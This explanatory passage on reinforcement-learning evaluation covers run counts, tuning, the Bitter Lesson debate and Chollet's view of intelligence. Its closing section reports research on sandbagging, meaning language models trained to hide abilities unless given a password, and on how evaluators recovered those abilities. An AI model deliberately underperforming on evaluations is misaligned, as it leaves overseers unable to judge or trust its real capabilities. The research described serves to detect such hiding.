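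Researchers often don't have enough computing time for a hundred runs. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of processor time. They recommend that researchers with three to ten runs report a range of plausible scores and use the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. This requires fewer runs than the median and limits the effect of a few extreme scores, but it doesn't make a very small sample reliable. In *CRAX*, the range of plausible scores on two tasks was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

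More runs do not make up for having too few test levels. If $n$ trained agents each play the same $m$ levels, the variance of their average score as an estimate for new levels is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{level}}^2}{m}$$

plus a term for luck within each game. Training more agents shrinks only the first part. The Obstacle Tower Challenge had five test towers, so a team could have trained a thousand agents and still not known precisely how well they would do on other towers. When two teams play the same towers, some of this error cancels out, but not if one agent's strengths happen to suit those towers.

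*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measured both sources of error in a set of small grid worlds, comparing a network with memory and one without. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 percentage points took 21 runs on the 64 test maps, but 178 runs if the result was also to hold for new maps. Recording only whether each run had learned the task was much less efficient, taking 93 runs to detect a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs and 369 to detect a 5-point difference.

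### Fair budgets and fair tuning

Reporting the best of many settings inflates a score, just as reporting the best of several tests does. Testing the chosen version again with new seeds corrects this. When *RLDISCOVER* retested its selected algorithms this way, the scores fell on seven of nine tasks.

Unequal tuning can also change how methods rank. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, using 114 datasets from robotics, navigation and Atari games. Behavioural cloning had often ranked near the bottom in an earlier comparison but was much more competitive after tuning. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL overtook another, BCQ, once both were well tuned. A paper that compares a carefully tuned new method with an untuned cloned agent may therefore make reinforcement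 learning look more useful than it is.

Omi and colleagues also cite an earlier study of tens of thousands of agents that learned by practice, which found that details such as a network's initial outputs can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Another cited study found that methods for imitating a demonstrator ranked differently when the demonstrations came from people instead of programs. Contest teams therefore cannot assume that the method that works best with a scripted bot's demonstrations will also work best with human recordings.

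Whether two methods had equal resources depends on what is counted. MineRL's limit of 8 million steps covered the agent's own practice but not the human play in the recordings. Counting total experience would have favoured demonstrations less, and counting the designers' working hours would have included the time they spent writing rules or choosing rewards. Researchers can't match methods on every measure at once, so they have to say which ones they matched.

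The size of the budget also affects which method wins. In DeepMind's Go experiment, a contest that ended after a few hours would have favoured the network trained on human games, and one that lasted two days would have favoured self-play. Testing at several budgets would show both results.

These checks are possible only if a team reports everything it did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* recommends reporting all settings, implementation details and evaluation methods for both the new method and the baselines. A full account of a contest entry would also cover recordings, added rewards, changes to the actions, special starting points and the number of discarded training runs.

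### Does built-in knowledge hold progress back?

Even a perfect set of ablations would show only how much built-in knowledge helps now. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argues that such knowledge always helps at first, but in the long run stops bringing improvements and can even prevent them. He claims that the breakthrough eventually comes from an approach that uses search or learning with far more computation.

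The argument rests on the falling price of computing, which makes much more computing power available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. A system full of hand-made parts is often too complicated to use the extra power, and its designers have spent their time on those parts instead of on general methods.

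Sutton supports this with four examples. A program based on deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Programs using search and self-play did the same in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

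Sutton's examples are strong, but he chose them after the outcomes were known and does not count the cases where built-in structure remained useful. They show general methods overtaking hand-built ones, but it is harder to tell whether the hand-built systems delayed this or were the best option until computers became faster.

Sutton would expect built-in knowledge to win contests, since they last a few months and computing power is limited. The victory of scripted agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge is therefore no evidence against his argument. To test it properly, researchers would train agents with and without a given piece of knowledge, using many different amounts of computing power, and see whether the advantage shrinks, disappears or reverses as computing power grows. AlphaZero comes close to such a case, because it didn't use Go's symmetries and still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero,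 which did.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that human knowledge had only moved to other parts of these systems. Image-recognition networks, for example, depend on convolutional layers that people designed. People also choose the rest of the network and collect and label the training images. Brooks calls it sleight of hand to treat this as success without human input, and thinks researchers should compare everything each solution requires, including computing power, energy and human ingenuity.

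The clustering programs in the MineRL contest, and MSRL's search for better settings in the Procgen contest, required less knowledge of the particular game than a script would, but both still needed human design.

Sutton and Brooks agree on more facts than their essays suggest. Both accept that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain built-in invariances, but Sutton considers this very little compared with what the networks learn, while Brooks considers it essential. Marcus and DeepMind disagreed in much the same way about AlphaGo Zero. No experiment can settle how much built-in design counts as "very little".

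Sutton and Brooks disagree about whether computing will keep getting cheaper fast enough. Sutton relies on its cost continuing to fall exponentially, while Brooks cited computer architects who saw progress on single chips slowing sharply. They also disagree about what happens when someone removes a built-in part and adds computing power. Sutton expects the simpler system to win in the end. Brooks expects that learning something like convolution from data would take many times more computing for no good reason. Both could be right about different parts of a system.

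A reader's comment under Brooks's essay suggests judging built-in knowledge by whether it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Potential-based reward shaping meets this standard, but removing NetHack's number keys does not, because at least one useful command needs them.

### Is human data a ceiling?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply a similar argument to demonstrations, which are another form of human knowledge. They accept that training on human data has given systems a very wide range of abilities. But they argue that imitation alone is unlikely to take a system beyond human ability in many important fields, because new theorems and inventions are missing from the data. They also think that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, so further progress would have to come mainly from agents' own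 experience.

Silver and Sutton see a similar limit when people judge an agent's actions before anyone knows the results. If an expert marks down a good but unfamiliar idea, the agent learns to avoid it. They prefer rewards based on results in the world, such as exam scores for a tutoring program. To show how imitation preserves mistakes, they imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago. Such an agent might explain physics in Newton's terms and would have no access to quantum mechanics.

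"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, as its main example. AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This fits the paper's claim that experience should become the main source of improvement, but it does not show that the program could have started without the human proofs.

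The contest evidence suggests that the limit on an agent's performance depends on how it uses the human recordings. An agent that only copies them is not trained to outperform the demonstrator, but Salimans and Chen's Atari agent learned from the game's own points and scored slightly more than the recording it started from. A system that trained only by imitation and still discovered much that no person knew would be evidence against Silver and Sutton's argument, but one that started with human data and then improved through practice would not.

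### Bought skill

In a 2019 paper on measuring intelligence, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high score on a known task reveals little about a system's intelligence, because its developers can raise the score by adding knowledge or training data. ARC Prize still takes this view and describes skill at a known task as something developers can "buy".

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, explains Chollet's alternative. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. In rough form,

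$$\text{efficiency} \sim \frac{\text{skill gained on unfamiliar tasks}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games count against it, just as AutoAscend's thousands of lines of rules do. Chollet therefore sides with neither Sutton nor Brooks, who disagree about the best way to build a capable system. A method can be the best way to get a high score and still learn very inefficiently.

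Obstacle Tower shows why the distinction is useful. Unity's employees averaged 15.6 floors after five minutes of practice, and Compscience.org's agent averaged 16.0 after 10 billion steps. Their skill was about the same, but the people learned far faster. The standard is still hard to apply, because the employees did not start from scratch either. There is no agreed way to measure their earlier experience, an agent's practice and a language model's training text on the same scale.

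One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. A competition result can't settle that dispute, because it is about a definition. For an engineer who needs a program to play NetHack well, skill that comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data is as good as any other. Relying on such skill is a problem only for someone who expects the same agent to cope with a different game.

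### When the question is what a system can do with help

Safety evaluators test language models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and their results can affect how a company releases a model. They often need to know what a model can do with help, because its users may supply examples, tools or further training. A success with realistic help shows this directly. The evaluators' main worry is that a model will fail a weak test and they will wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

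*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a test set-up unless it states how the testers tried to bring those abilities out, a process called *capability elicitation*. The paper cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models which fail without tools or worked examples often succeed with better support.

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need a model that they know has a particular ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password and compared the results with the model's performance when given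 the password.

On tasks that required long answers, such as computer programs or mathematical solutions, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often restored performance in others too. In a small test with simple functions, models that had hidden the ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that had learned to hide it later.

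The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers without showing it demonstrations. This often worked for writing code. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. This is the same sparse-reward problem as in games, and demonstrations helped for the same reason.

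Greenblatt and colleagues had to distinguish help that reveals a model's ability from help that supplies it. They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they don't count a prompt as reasonable if it effectively contains the ability. For example, a prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary if the test is of French vocabulary. This distinction is harder to make when the help is training.

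*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic in which one team trained models, some with hidden abilities, and another tested them without knowing which were which. Changing the prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities. Training on one correct demonstration of the task being tested restored full performance in both models that had them, although the researchers did not try this on one of the two until after the exercise.

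The demonstration raised that model's score on a set of computer-security problems by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the demonstration did more than recover hidden ability. Models that were not hiding any ability sometimes improved too, by 10 points in two cases. Part of these gains may be luck, because the testers trained each model for many rounds and kept the round with the largest improvement, which is the same kind of selection that inflates contest scores.

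The clearest case of teaching was tic-tac-toe, where most models rose to nearly 100 per cent after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. A contest agent that replays a recorded route through a fixed level succeeds for the same reason.

Whether training reveals or teaches an ability matters less if the people an evaluator is worried about can train the model themselves. If training on one example adds 35 points, they can get those points too. The distinction matters more when users can only send prompts, because a test that includes training may overstate what they can achieve.

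Even training on demonstrations can fail to reveal a model's abilities. When Greenblatt and colleagues used worse demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often remained far below their hidden level. In both experiments, researchers deliberately trained the models to hide abilities, and abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model may perform better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. Training it to copy people could then lower its score and lead evaluators to underestimate it.
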